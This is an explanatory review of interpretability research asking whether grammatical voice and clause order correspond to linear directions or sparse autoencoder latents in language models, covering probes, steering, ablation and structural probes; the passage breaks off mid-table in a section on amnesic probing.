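# Sparse autoencoder latents for syntax: do voice and clause order have their own directions in a language model?

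## Background: voice, clause order and directions in a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It turns each piece into a vector, a long list of numbers, and researchers search those vectors for properties of the text, such as voice and clause order. Voice is whether the grammatical subject performs the action or is acted on. "The dog chased the cat" is active and "The cat was chased by the dog" is passive, though both report the same event. Clause order is which clause or phrase comes first when the meaning stays fixed, as in "When he left, she slept" and "She slept when he left". Both examples are minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the property under study, or as nearly so as English allows.

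The question is whether voice and clause order each have their own direction in a model's vector space. If they do, we could tell from one number which member of a pair the model had read, and changing that number might change what the model writes. The question comes from SLAM, a study that steers Google's Gemma 2 with directions for voice and word order. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released public collections of directions for the same family of models, so anyone can look for an answer.

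### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts a text into tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks. For the examples here each word and each punctuation mark can count as one token, so the active sentence has six tokens with its full stop and the passive one has eight. Every token starts with a fixed vector, its embedding, which then passes through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

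x′ = x + attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x″ = x′ + feed-forward(x′)

The attention step brings in information from other tokens, while the feed-forward step works on one token's vector alone. Each step adds to the vector, so at any depth it equals the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that each layer writes to and later layers read from. What a layer writes stays there unless another layer cancels it. An activation is the value of the residual stream for one token after one layer.

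Attention in these models reaches only the current token and earlier ones, so an activation cannot depend on words that come later. In "The cat was chased", no activation at "The cat" can depend on whether the sentence will be passive. Even at "was" the sentence could continue with "asleep", so the passive is clear only at "chased". Clause order is clear from the first word of "When he left, she slept", which marks a fronted clause, but in "She slept when he left" it stays open until "when".

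The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special role. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, and the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore little reason to expect a single coordinate to represent the passive voice, so researchers look for directions instead.

### Directions, projections and subspaces

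A direction is a vector of length one. An activation's projection onto a direction is a single number that measures how far the activation extends along it. It is calculated by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. Residual streams have hundreds of coordinates in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, but three are enough to show the arithmetic.

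Let the direction be u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose the active sentence gives the activation (1, 0, 2) and the passive sentence gives (1.6, 0.8, 2). The projections are

active: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0.6

passive: 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 + 0 × 2 = 1.6

A threshold at 1.1 separates them. A linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations, works the same way but learns its weights and threshold from many labelled sentences. Subtracting the active activation from the passive one also finds u, without training a classifier. Here the result is (0.6, 0.8, 0), which is u. With real sentences, researchers average the activations of many sentences of each kind and subtract the active average from the passive one. This is called the difference in means.

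The third coordinate is 2 in both sentences, so it could represent anything they share, such as the dog. The first coordinate alone also separates the pair (1 versus 1.6), and so does the second (0 versus 0.8). So a working probe gives us one direction along which the sentences differ, and there may be many others.

A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions. In the toy example, the plane of the first two coordinates is a subspace that contains the entire difference between active and passive.

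### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

This line of work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents properties of its input as directions. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formulates this by writing an activation as a sum, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept present. The activation at "chased" might then be the sum of vectors for chasing, past time, passive voice and whatever else the model represents.

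In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has clear counterexamples. For example, transformer models place the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also calls the strong form almost certainly false for transformers, but accepts that directions approximate some properties well. The weak form has plenty of support but is hard to refute, because any feature that isn't a direction can count as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to a specific model, layer, property and dataset. Voice and clause order then need separate hypotheses, and support for either in one model does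 not carry over to another.

A probe's success can depend on exactly which property it tests for. In one case from the survey, researchers probed a model trained on records of Othello games. Probes for black against white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99% on the same model. So even if a probe for "passive" did poorly, the model might still have a clean direction for a related property, such as whether the first noun names the one acted on.

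A model also needs to track far more properties than its residual stream has coordinates, and it can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as coordinates. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two in overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

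Superposition causes interference between features. Suppose the direction for passive voice has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with a direction for legal vocabulary. If a passage's activation extends 8 units along the legal direction, that adds 0.8 units along the passive direction, even if the passage contains no passive verb. Superposition is still useful because rare features are seldom active together, and because the network's nonlinear steps can filter out small amounts of noise.

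### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a large overlapping set, one can try to recover the set. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has an encoder, a sparsity rule and a decoder:

f = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here x is an activation from the language model. The encoder multiplies it by the matrix W and adds the offsets b, which gives one score for each unit, or latent. There are many more latents than coordinates in x. The autoencoders in *Gemma Scope* have between about 16,000 and a million latents, and the largest one trained on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) has 16 million. The rule σ sets most of the scores to zero, and the remaining scores are the latents' activation values, f. The decoder multiplies each value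 by that latent's direction, a column of D, and adds the results and a constant vector c to get x̂, the rebuilt activation. The full set of latents is called the dictionary.

Training pushes down a loss of the general form

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the second penalizes latent activity, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Researchers report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active on a token.

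There are three common sparsity rules, and the toy example shows why the choice matters. A latent with encoder weights u scores 0.6 on the active sentence and 1.6 on the passive one. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, and an L1 penalty on the sum of the activation values. A plain ReLU keeps both scores, so the latent also fires on the active sentence. An offset of −1.1 prevents this, but it also reduces the passive sentence's value from 1.6 to 0.5. The L1 penalty adds to this error because it grows with the activation values, so training pushes them all towards zero.

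In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) replaced the ReLU with a JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold, sets scores below it to zero and leaves scores above it unchanged. With the threshold at 1.1, the latent gives 0 on the active sentence and the full 1.6 on the passive. Their penalty counts the nonzero latents, regardless of their size. The TopK rule of Gao and colleagues needs no such penalty because it keeps only the k largest scores on each token. Whether a passive latent stays nonzero on a token therefore depends on how high the other latents score there.

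A latent's activation value is the amount of its decoder direction that the autoencoder uses to rebuild a token's vector. Lieberum and colleagues keep every decoder direction at length one, so a value of 3 means a contribution three units long. Turning the latent up adds more of its decoder direction to the residual stream. The encoder weights determine when the latent fires, and in most current dictionaries they differ from the decoder direction. People, or language models working for them, label the latent afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is most active, as *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) illustrates.

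The part of x that x̂ misses can have a large effect on the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's own activations with their 16-million-latent reconstruction, the model's predictions fell to the level of one trained with 10% of the computing power. A grammatical property can be represented in that missing part, where no search through latents will find it. If training penalizes every latent that fires, an autoencoder may also learn a latent for the passive but none for the active, because active clauses are much more common in English.

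### Steering, ablation and patching

A model may not use a property that researchers find in its activations. To test whether it does, researchers intervene while the model runs. Steering adds a direction to the residual stream to change what the model writes. Ablation sets a latent to zero, or removes a direction, to see what the model can no longer do. Patching replaces an activation with the one the model had on another sentence.

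In the toy example, steering adds u to the active activation (1, 0, 2) and yields (1.6, 0.8, 2), which is exactly the passive activation. Ablating u subtracts each activation's projection onto u. This leaves both sentences at (0.64, −0.48, 2), so no probe could tell them apart. Real activations never match this exactly, and whether steering makes the model write a passive has to be tested by experiment.

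Researchers can also patch a few latents and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues run the model on both sentences, take the difference in each chosen latent's value, and add the latent's decoder direction, scaled by that difference, to the original activation. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, explain that edits should start from the original activation because using an edited reconstruction also discards the reconstruction error. Researchers then can't separate the effect of the edit from the effect of losing that error.

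### Four senses of "localised"

A claim that a model localises voice can mean that a linear probe can read voice, that voice is confined to a small subspace, that intervening on one direction changes it, or that a single latent captures it. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguished probes, subspaces and steering vectors. They proved that the three can be unified by measuring angles so that properties that can vary independently, such as language and gender, are at right angles. But as Lee and colleagues stress, the proof covers only the final layer, and most experiments on syntax study earlier layers. In those layers, each of the four senses needs its own evidence, because each can hold without the next.

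Suppose a model stored the passive separately for each of 100 verbs, so that "was chased" moved the activation along one direction, "was praised" along another, and so on, with all 100 directions at right angles to each other. A probe whose weights are the sum of these directions would identify every passive correctly. Yet the differences between active and passive would span 100 dimensions, so no small subspace would contain them.

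A property can also be confined to a small subspace without being controllable along a single direction. The days of the week lie on a circle in a plane, but no fixed vector moves every day to the next, because the steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday point in nearly opposite directions. Or later layers may not use the subspace, in which case changing the activations within it has no effect on the output. Lee and colleagues treat whether a representation forms and whether the model uses it as separate claims.

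A direction can also steer well without matching any single latent. Suppose a dictionary has one latent along (1, 0, 0) and another along (0, 1, 0). Adding u turns the active activation into the passive one, but this dictionary represents the change as a rise of 0.6 in one latent and 0.8 in the other, and no latent has the direction u. This happens often in real dictionaries and is called splitting. In a related fault, absorption, a specialised latent fires in place of a general one in some cases. For example, a latent for passives in crime reports might fire on those passives while the general passive latent stays at zero. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that a latent can be inactive even when the information is present. Gao and colleagues tested how well single latents predict 61 yes-or-no properties. For each property, they fitted a separate probe to every latent and kept the best score.

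A direction can satisfy one of the four senses without satisfying the others. For example, a latent can track the passive perfectly and have no effect on the output. Even a successful intervention can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which the patched direction mixed two components, one that varied with the concept but had no effect on the output, and another that was normally inactive but could change the output. Patching joined the two and changed the answer through a route the model does not ordinarily use.

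A property can also be located by layer and token position. Lee and colleagues cite a broad comparison, covering behaviours such as refusal and flattery, in which probing and steering both worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. Voice might be readable at the participle but not before it, or at the full stop, where attention can combine information from the whole sentence.

### Markers and categories

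English marks the passive with a form of "be", a participle such as "chased", and often the word "by". A latent that fires on any of these will perfectly separate "The dog chased the cat" from "The cat was chased by the dog", even if it doesn't represent the passive as a category. The same is true of a probe that has learned to detect these words.

Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that fires almost only on apostrophes, and ablating it mainly lowers the model's score for a following "s". Other latents in the same dictionary fire on the apostrophes in "we'll" and in "don't". Each of these latents responds to particular text in a particular context, and a dictionary could handle "was" and "by" the same way. A label can make such a latent seem more general than it is. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that it fires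 on every "stop" still scores highly on a common automatic test, because the test gives too little weight to false alarms. A latent labelled "passive voice" from its top examples may also respond to something narrower.

The remedy is to pull marker and category apart:

| Sentence | Markers present | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| The cat was asleep by the door | "was", "by" | active |
| The dog had chased the cat | participle | active |
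| The cat got chased | participle, no "was" or "by" | passive |
| The cat was chased | "was", participle, no "by" | passive |

A latent for the category should fire on the last two sentences and not on the first two, even when the nouns and verbs change. Lamsiyah and colleagues ask for this kind of control whenever a study claims a grammatical feature. Probes should be controlled in the same way. Park and colleagues note that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could also pick up maleness. Similarly, a probe for voice could pick up length, because passive sentences are longer than their active counterparts. The clause-order pair has the same problem, because "When" is capitalized in only one of the sentences and only one has a comma.

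### Tokens and sentences

Clause order is a property of a whole sentence, and voice of a whole clause, but a latent has a separate value on every token. A study has to reduce these values to one, and the method it uses can decide the result. Suppose a latent has the value 4 on "was" in the passive sentence and 0 on the other seven tokens. Its maximum over the sentence is 4, its mean is 0.5 and its value on the last token is 0. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) replicates a method that takes the maximum over tokens before it classifies a text, which suits a property marked by a high value on a single token.

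Clause order is harder to detect from pooled activations because pooling discards position. A latent that fires with value 1 on each word of a "when" clause fires on three tokens in both "When he left, she slept" and "She slept when he left", so its maximum is 1 in both. Its mean is 3/7 in the first and 3/6 in the second, but only because the first has a comma. The alternative is to compare activations at one chosen token, such as "slept". When the model reaches that token, it has already processed the "when" clause in the first sentence but not in the second, so a latent that marks a main clause after a fronted one could fire there. A study that reads only the final token would miss it, unless a later layer had carried the information forward.

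Some newer designs change the autoencoder. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that takes ordinary token-by-token activations and learns a separate timescale for each latent, so that some latents can stay active across a stretch of text. That might suit a property of clauses, but a latent could also stay active only because the same words recur. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose varying repetition and continuity of meaning independently to find out which one keeps the latent active.

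The mismatch also affects patching. The third token is "chased" in the active sentence and "was" in the passive, so an experimenter who swaps activations position by position exchanges a verb's activations for an auxiliary's. Any change in the output may then have little to do with voice.

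## Probes that read voice, clause order and sentence trees from activations

Researchers looked for grammatical voice in a network's vectors before transformers existed. Their probes found it, but how much a probe's score means depends heavily on the baseline.

### Voice in translation encoders

Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016), in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, trained a recurrent network to translate English into French. Its encoder read each English sentence word by word and compressed it into a vector of 1,000 numbers. The researchers labelled 10,000 English sentences as active or passive by applying rules to parse trees, then fitted a linear probe to the vectors of 9,000 sentences and tested it on the other 1,000. The probe classified 92.8% correctly, compared with 82.8% for always answering "active".

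That ten-point gap is real, but the probe's errors could still be mostly missed passives. The test set held about 172 passives, and the probe made 72 errors. If every error was a missed passive, the probe identified only about 100 of them.

The probe scored only 82.7% on vectors from a second network, which learned to reproduce its English input instead of translating it. That is no better than always predicting "active". The network still copied sentences almost word for word, so its encoder must have passed on whatever distinguishes a passive sentence from an active one. A vector can therefore contain information about voice without having a direction along which a linear probe can read it.

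In a fuller test, Shi and colleagues added a network that translates into German and a parser that turns sentences into trees. Probes on the translators and the parser reached about 95% accuracy for voice, and about the same for tense (past or not). The team also discarded the least useful of the 1,000 coordinates until ten remained, and accuracy on both properties hardly fell. This finding may not carry over to transformers, because these recurrent networks update each coordinate through its own gate, which gives single coordinates a role that they lack in the residual stream.

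Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019), in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, tested 75 recurrent language models for voice without using a probe. They briefly trained each model on 20 more sentences with one structure, then measured how much better it predicted new sentences. Some sentences had passive relative clauses ("the conspiracy that was welcomed by the employee") and others had object relative clauses ("the conspiracy that the employee welcomed"). Training on one kind of passive clause helped more with another kind of passive clause than with clauses that shared neither voice nor the presence of "that". The training and test sentences had almost no content words in common, but they did share function words. The passive clauses in the paper's examples all contain "by", so the models may have learned to predict that word.

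### Clause patterns and swapped clauses

Shi and colleagues also probed for something close to clause order. They labelled each sentence with the sequence of its top-level phrases. "She slept" is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, while "After dinner she slept" has a prepositional phrase in front, so it gets a different label. The probe chose among the 19 most common patterns and "other". On every network it was more accurate than always guessing the most frequent label, and the margin was much larger on the translation networks than on the copying networks.

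*What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) uses the same task and adds a baseline that ignores word order. It balances the 20 patterns, so guessing scores 5%. A probe on the plain average of a sentence's word vectors scored 68.1%, and a probe on the best translation encoder scored 82.5%. Most of the clause pattern can therefore be guessed from which words are present. For example, a question that starts with "How" nearly always contains an auxiliary verb as well. For tense, the word average scored 89.1% and the best translation encoder scored 90.5%. Shi and colleagues had no such baseline for voice, where an average would still include the vectors for "was" and "by".

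Conneau and colleagues included one task, "coordination inversion", that is much harder to solve from words alone. They took sentences made of two coordinate clauses and swapped the clauses in half of them. For example, "It was late, but she kept reading" would become "She kept reading, but it was late." The probe has to classify each sentence as intact or inverted. They trained it on 100,000 sentences and tested it on 10,000, balanced the lengths of the clauses, and never used both versions of a sentence.

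| Vectors given to the probe | Accuracy on swapped clauses |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% |
| Average of word vectors | 54.8% |
| Untrained recurrent encoder | 68.3% |
| Best encoder (English–German translation) | 76.2% |
| Human judges | 85.0% |

Training accounts for only eight points of the best encoder's lead over guessing. The untrained encoder already beat guessing by 18 points, because even with random weights it combines good word vectors in a way that depends on their order. The probe was a small neural network with a nonlinear layer, so these results do not show that a linear probe could do the same.

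Coordination inversion also changes more than the order of the clauses. When "She slept when he left" becomes "When he left, she slept", the word "when" moves with its clause. In coordination inversion, "but" stays in the middle while the clauses trade places, and the result often makes less sense. Both versions have the form clause, "but", clause, so the probe has to distinguish them by plausibility, which is why Conneau and colleagues classed the task as semantic. An encoder could represent the order of the clauses perfectly and still fail. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) later applied the same pair of inversion tests to BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. The upper half of BERT's layers separated intact sentences from those with two neighbouring words swapped, which is an easier test than swapping clauses.

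### The structural probe

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) asked whether activations contain a sentence's entire parse tree, rather than a single label for the sentence such as "passive" or "swapped". They used dependency trees, in which each word except the root is linked to the word it depends on. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them.

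Their probe is a matrix B that maps every word's activation h into a new space. It predicts the tree distance between words i and j as

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

which is the squared length of the difference between their two activations, after B. Training looks for one B that works for all sentences. For a sentence of n words it minimizes

(1/n²) Σ |tree distance(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²|

over all pairs of words, and then averages over sentences.

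"Cats were chased" is enough to show how it works. Both "cats" and "were" depend on "chased", so each is one link from it and they are two links from each other. Suppose the activations are

cats: (1, 0, 4)

were: (0, 1, 4)

chased: (0, 0, 1)

The raw squared distances are 2 between "cats" and "were" and 10 for each of the other pairs, so the two words with no link between them are the closest. Now let B keep the first two coordinates and drop the third:

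B = (1 0 0; 0 1 0)

The points become (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The squared distance is 1 from "cats" to "chased", 1 from "were" to "chased", and 2 from "cats" to "were", which matches the tree exactly. To draw the tree, one joins the closest pairs first and skips any link that would close a loop.

Squaring the distances matters because of how trees branch. If a verb has three dependents, each is one link from the verb and two links from the other dependents. Ordinary straight-line distances can't match these counts, because three points that are each 1 away from a centre can't all be 2 away from each other. Squared distances match them when the three links are at right angles. Hewitt and Manning chose squared distances because they worked better in practice.

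They ran the probe on BERT and on ELMo, a recurrent model also from 2018, using newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, a hand-parsed corpus. The score is the share of tree links that the probe places correctly, ignoring their labels and which word depends on which.

| Activations | Links placed correctly |
|---|---|
| None: each word linked to the next | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% |
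| The same vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

A companion probe used squared length to predict each word's depth in the tree. At layer 16 of BERT-large, it identified the top word in 90.1% of sentences, compared with 64.4% for the untrained layer.

Accuracy stopped improving once the space that B maps into had 64 to 128 dimensions, although these models' activations have 768 or 1,024. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) calls the part of the activations that B keeps the "syntactic subspace". This is evidence for the second sense of "localised", confinement to a small subspace, but the subspace holds the tree as a whole.

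### What the tree probe leaves open

A perfect structural probe could miss both voice and clause order. "Cats were sleeping" is active and "Cats were chased" is passive, but their dependency trees have the same shape because the subject and the auxiliary both depend on the verb. Without labels on the links, the distances between words are identical. In both "When he left, she slept" and "She slept when he left", "she" and "left" depend on "slept", and "when" and "he" depend on "left". The tree does not record which clause comes first, so a perfect probe gives the same distances for both orders.

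The probe also works on pairs of words, so it doesn't find a direction along which a single token's activation is more or less passive, or a vector one could add to a single activation to steer it. BERT processes the whole sentence at once, so its activation at "cats" can depend on the later word "chased". In a decoder-only model, which writes text from left to right, the activation at "cats" can depend only on "cats" and the words before it.

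Hewitt and Manning described their test as one of an "extremely strict notion" of syntax, and they expected other probes to test other notions. Later papers often credit them with broader findings. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) collects several examples, including one that credits them with finding "impressive degrees of syntactic structure in Transformer encodings", and argues that no probing study had yet separated syntax from meaning. In "The dog chased the cat", a probe may link "dog" to "chased" because dogs chase things. The paper tested two probes on sentences of invented words with English endings, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", and the probes did not generalize well to them.

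*A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) introduced one of those two probes. It has the same matrix B as the structural probe, but it is trained to make the closest pairs of words form the right tree, whatever their exact distances. It beat the structural probe in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English. Changing the training goal recovered many more links from the same activations, so a structural probe's score is a poor estimate of how much of the tree they contain.

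### Grammar layer by layer

BERT-large gave its best trees at layers 15 and 16 of 24, and researchers soon asked whether different kinds of grammar belong to different depths. The best-known answer is from Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. They trained probes on the first few layers together, added one layer at a time, and recorded how much each new layer improved the score. From these gains they calculated an "expected layer":

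expected layer = Σ (layer × gain at that layer) / Σ gains

In BERT-large it came to about 3 for parts of speech, 6 for dependency links and 9 for coreference (which noun a pronoun refers to). Older language software ran these steps in roughly the same order, which explains the paper's title.

The expected layer is an average, so it can hide a lot of overlap. Suppose a probe gains 6 points at layer 2 and another 2 points at layer 10. Its expected layer is (12 + 20)/8 = 4, although a quarter of the gain came at layer 10. Tenney and colleagues found sentences in which BERT's early grammatical prediction changed after later layers had resolved the meaning.

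Later work has kept the rough order but dropped the idea of separate stages. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformers. Of the 56 that report where probes worked best, most point to the middle layers, but they usually describe syntax as stronger there and rarely as absent elsewhere. Graichen and colleagues favour the view that the change is gradual, across overlapping layers.

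Depth also seems to matter within syntax. *Derivational Probing* (2025) combined the structural probe with the expected-layer measure to track how a tree builds up across layers. According to *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), that study showed that BERT builds trees from the bottom up. Vigneaux and colleagues' own probes recovered links between distant words better in deeper layers. A search through the dictionary for a single layer could therefore miss some syntax latents. An early layer could connect "was" and "chased", which are adjacent, while the link between two clauses may appear only later.

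### How much the probe learns by itself

A probe with enough parameters can learn a task from almost any set of distinct vectors, in which case its accuracy reflects its own training more than the model's. The untrained encoders above are one check on this, because they give the same probe poorer activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses another check, which keeps the activations and changes the labels.

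Take part-of-speech tagging, where the probe labels each word as noun, verb and so on. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a tag at random and keeps it. "Dog" might be an adverb wherever it occurs, and "ran" a preposition. These tags have no pattern, so a probe can only memorize them one word at a time. Hewitt and Liang define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

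and argue that a good probe should score high on the first and low on the second.

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe and a small neural network both tagged the parts of speech of about 97% of words correctly. But the network also learned about 93% of the random tags, so its accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Its selectivity, the difference between its accuracy on real and random tags, was under 5 points, compared with about 26 for the linear probe. Tagging was slightly more accurate from the first layer, but selectivity was higher on the second, so which layer seems to represent parts of speech better depends on the measure used.

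One of several replies is to keep probes simple. Hewitt and Liang found that shrinking a probe's hidden layer and training it on less data made it more selective, while dropout, a common way to stop networks from memorizing, did not help. Most work on directions uses linear probes, which are already among the simpler kinds.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued instead that the most accurate probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain, however complex the probe is. But the activations are computed from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about its grammar than the sentence does. On this view, researchers should ask how easy the information is to extract rather than how much of it there is.

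*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how easily a probe learns a property by how many bits it takes to send the property's labels to someone who already has the activations. If half of 1,000 sentences are passive, their voice labels take 1 bit each, or 1,000 bits in total. A probe that gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 would cut this to about 152 bits, since −log₂ 0.9 is about 0.152. The receiver needs the same probe to decode the labels, so the sender transmits the first few in full, both sides train a probe on them and use it to encode and decode the next batch, and so on. The total code is shorter for a property that the probe learns from a few examples than for one it has to memorize, even if its final accuracy is the same for both.

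A similar control for voice could assign each verb an arbitrary label, so that "chased" always counts as A and "praised" always as B. This would detect a probe that memorizes verbs, but not one that relies on "was" and "by". A probe that relies on those markers would score very well on either measure, because it learns quickly, works on new verbs and fails the random task. Detecting it requires sentences that contain the markers without the passive, or the passive without the markers.

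### Probes on decoder-only models

BERT accounts for 30% of the results in Graichen and colleagues' review, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. The most detailed tree probe on newer models is the polar probe, which Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues describe in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024). They ran it on BERT-large and on two decoder-only models, Llama 2 and Mistral, with 7 billion parameters each.

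The structural probe cannot tell "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat", because the distances are the same. The polar probe reads distance in the same way but also uses direction. For each pair of linked words it takes the difference s = hᵢ − hⱼ and trains B so that differences of the same grammatical type line up and those of different types are at right angles. This adds a second term to the training loss:

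(cos(Bs, Bs′) − t)²

Here s and s′ are the differences for two links, and t is 1 if the links have the same type and 0 if not. In the toy example, after applying B, the step from "chased" to "cats" is (1, 0) and the step from "chased" to "were" is (0, 1). The first could mean "subject of" and the second "auxiliary of". Reversing the first step gives (−1, 0), so the sign shows which word depends on the other.

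One test scored how well the angle between two links shows whether they have the same type, with 50% as chance and 100% as perfect. The polar probe scored 95% and the structural probe 74%. Raw activations without a probe scored 80%, probably because nouns already cluster with nouns and verbs with verbs. A polar probe on an untrained language model scored 50%, so the probe wasn't producing the pattern by itself. Performance peaked with 128 dimensions, about a thirtieth of Llama 2's 4,096.

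The probe was most accurate at layer 16 in all three models, where it got a link, its type and its direction all correct for 62.9% of links in Llama 2, 60.6% in Mistral and 70.2% in BERT-large. A likely reason for BERT-large's lead is that it processes each word using the words on both sides, while in the other two models only the later word of a linked pair can record the link. Size can't explain the lead, because BERT-large has a twentieth as many parameters as the other two.

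Of the methods in this line of work, the polar probe comes closest to finding a direction for voice. Its training data is annotated with Universal Dependencies, which allows separate labels for the subjects of passive and active verbs. A probe trained on those labels would have to represent the two kinds of subject with different directions. Each direction would still describe the difference between two words' activations rather than either word's activation alone. B can also stretch and skew the space, so links at right angles after B is applied may not be at right angles in the residual stream. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) extends the method from syntax to meaning.

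*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, tested both tree probes on natural and controlled sentences, again at layer 16. Putting adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", cut accuracy on the subject–verb link by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 once the two were three words apart. On links ten levels down in a tree, the probes did no better than raw activations. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", they tended to attach the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet", which no correct parse does. The words' predictability made little difference. Diego-Simón and colleagues suspect these failures come from the training data, where most linked words are neighbours, but allow that the models may not encode these links accurately, or may encode them in a way that no linear map can recover.

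*Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) applied structural probes to Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 before and after adding a module that feeds them parse trees. The trees became easier to recover mainly in the lower and upper layers, which is consistent with the middle layers already containing most of what a linear probe can find. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) used structural probes to compare the probe distance between a pair of words across constructions. The distance was typically 2 to 3 and varied by only 0.1 to 0.5 between constructions.

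Probes now recover syntax so reliably that another success adds little. Graichen and colleagues found that 85% of 147 probing studies succeeded, though publication bias may inflate the figure. Success rates barely differed between grammatical phenomena, even though models handle some, such as agreement, much better than others, such as argument structure. Probing success is therefore a poor measure of how well a model handles a phenomenon. Testing whether a model uses the information a probe reads requires an intervention, and only 19% of the studies in the review included one.

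Breaking the scores down by type of link shows a difference between voice and clause order. Vigneaux and colleagues did this for about 40 types, mainly on BERT-base, and repeated the analysis on four other models, including the decoders GPT-2 and GPT-J. The link between a passive auxiliary and its verb ("was" and "chased") was among the easiest to recover, while the link between a main verb and the verb of an adverbial clause ("slept" and "left") was among the hardest. The two links are about equally common in the corpus, so frequency doesn't explain the difference.

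Distance explains much of the gap. In a regression, doubling the typical distance between two linked words lowers the recovery rate by about 17 percentage points. Links are also harder to recover when their head words vary more in meaning. These two factors and the variation in distance together account for about 74% of the differences between types.

Some of the easiest links depend heavily on word order. Vigneaux and colleagues found that scores for these links fell when they probed a model trained on shuffled sentences. They suggest that models may learn such links by recognizing short, fixed sequences of words. A probe could then score highly on "was chased" by using a form of "be" followed closely by a participle, without relying on the passive as a category.

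## Filler-gap sentences and relative clauses: directions found by intervention

A linear probe can detect at every layer of BERT whether a word is inside a relative clause, but changing that information affects BERT's predictions of "is" versus "are" only in the middle layers. The most detailed intervention experiments on sentence structure concern questions and relative clauses, and they cover voice and clause order in only a few places.

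### Deleting a property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted a property from BERT's activations to test whether the model uses it. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions it relied on from every activation, and repeated this on the edited activations until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the edited activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

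Before any editing, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly. The figure is so high because the word itself was part of the input.

| Property deleted | Directions removed, of 768 | Probe accuracy before | Words correct after | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
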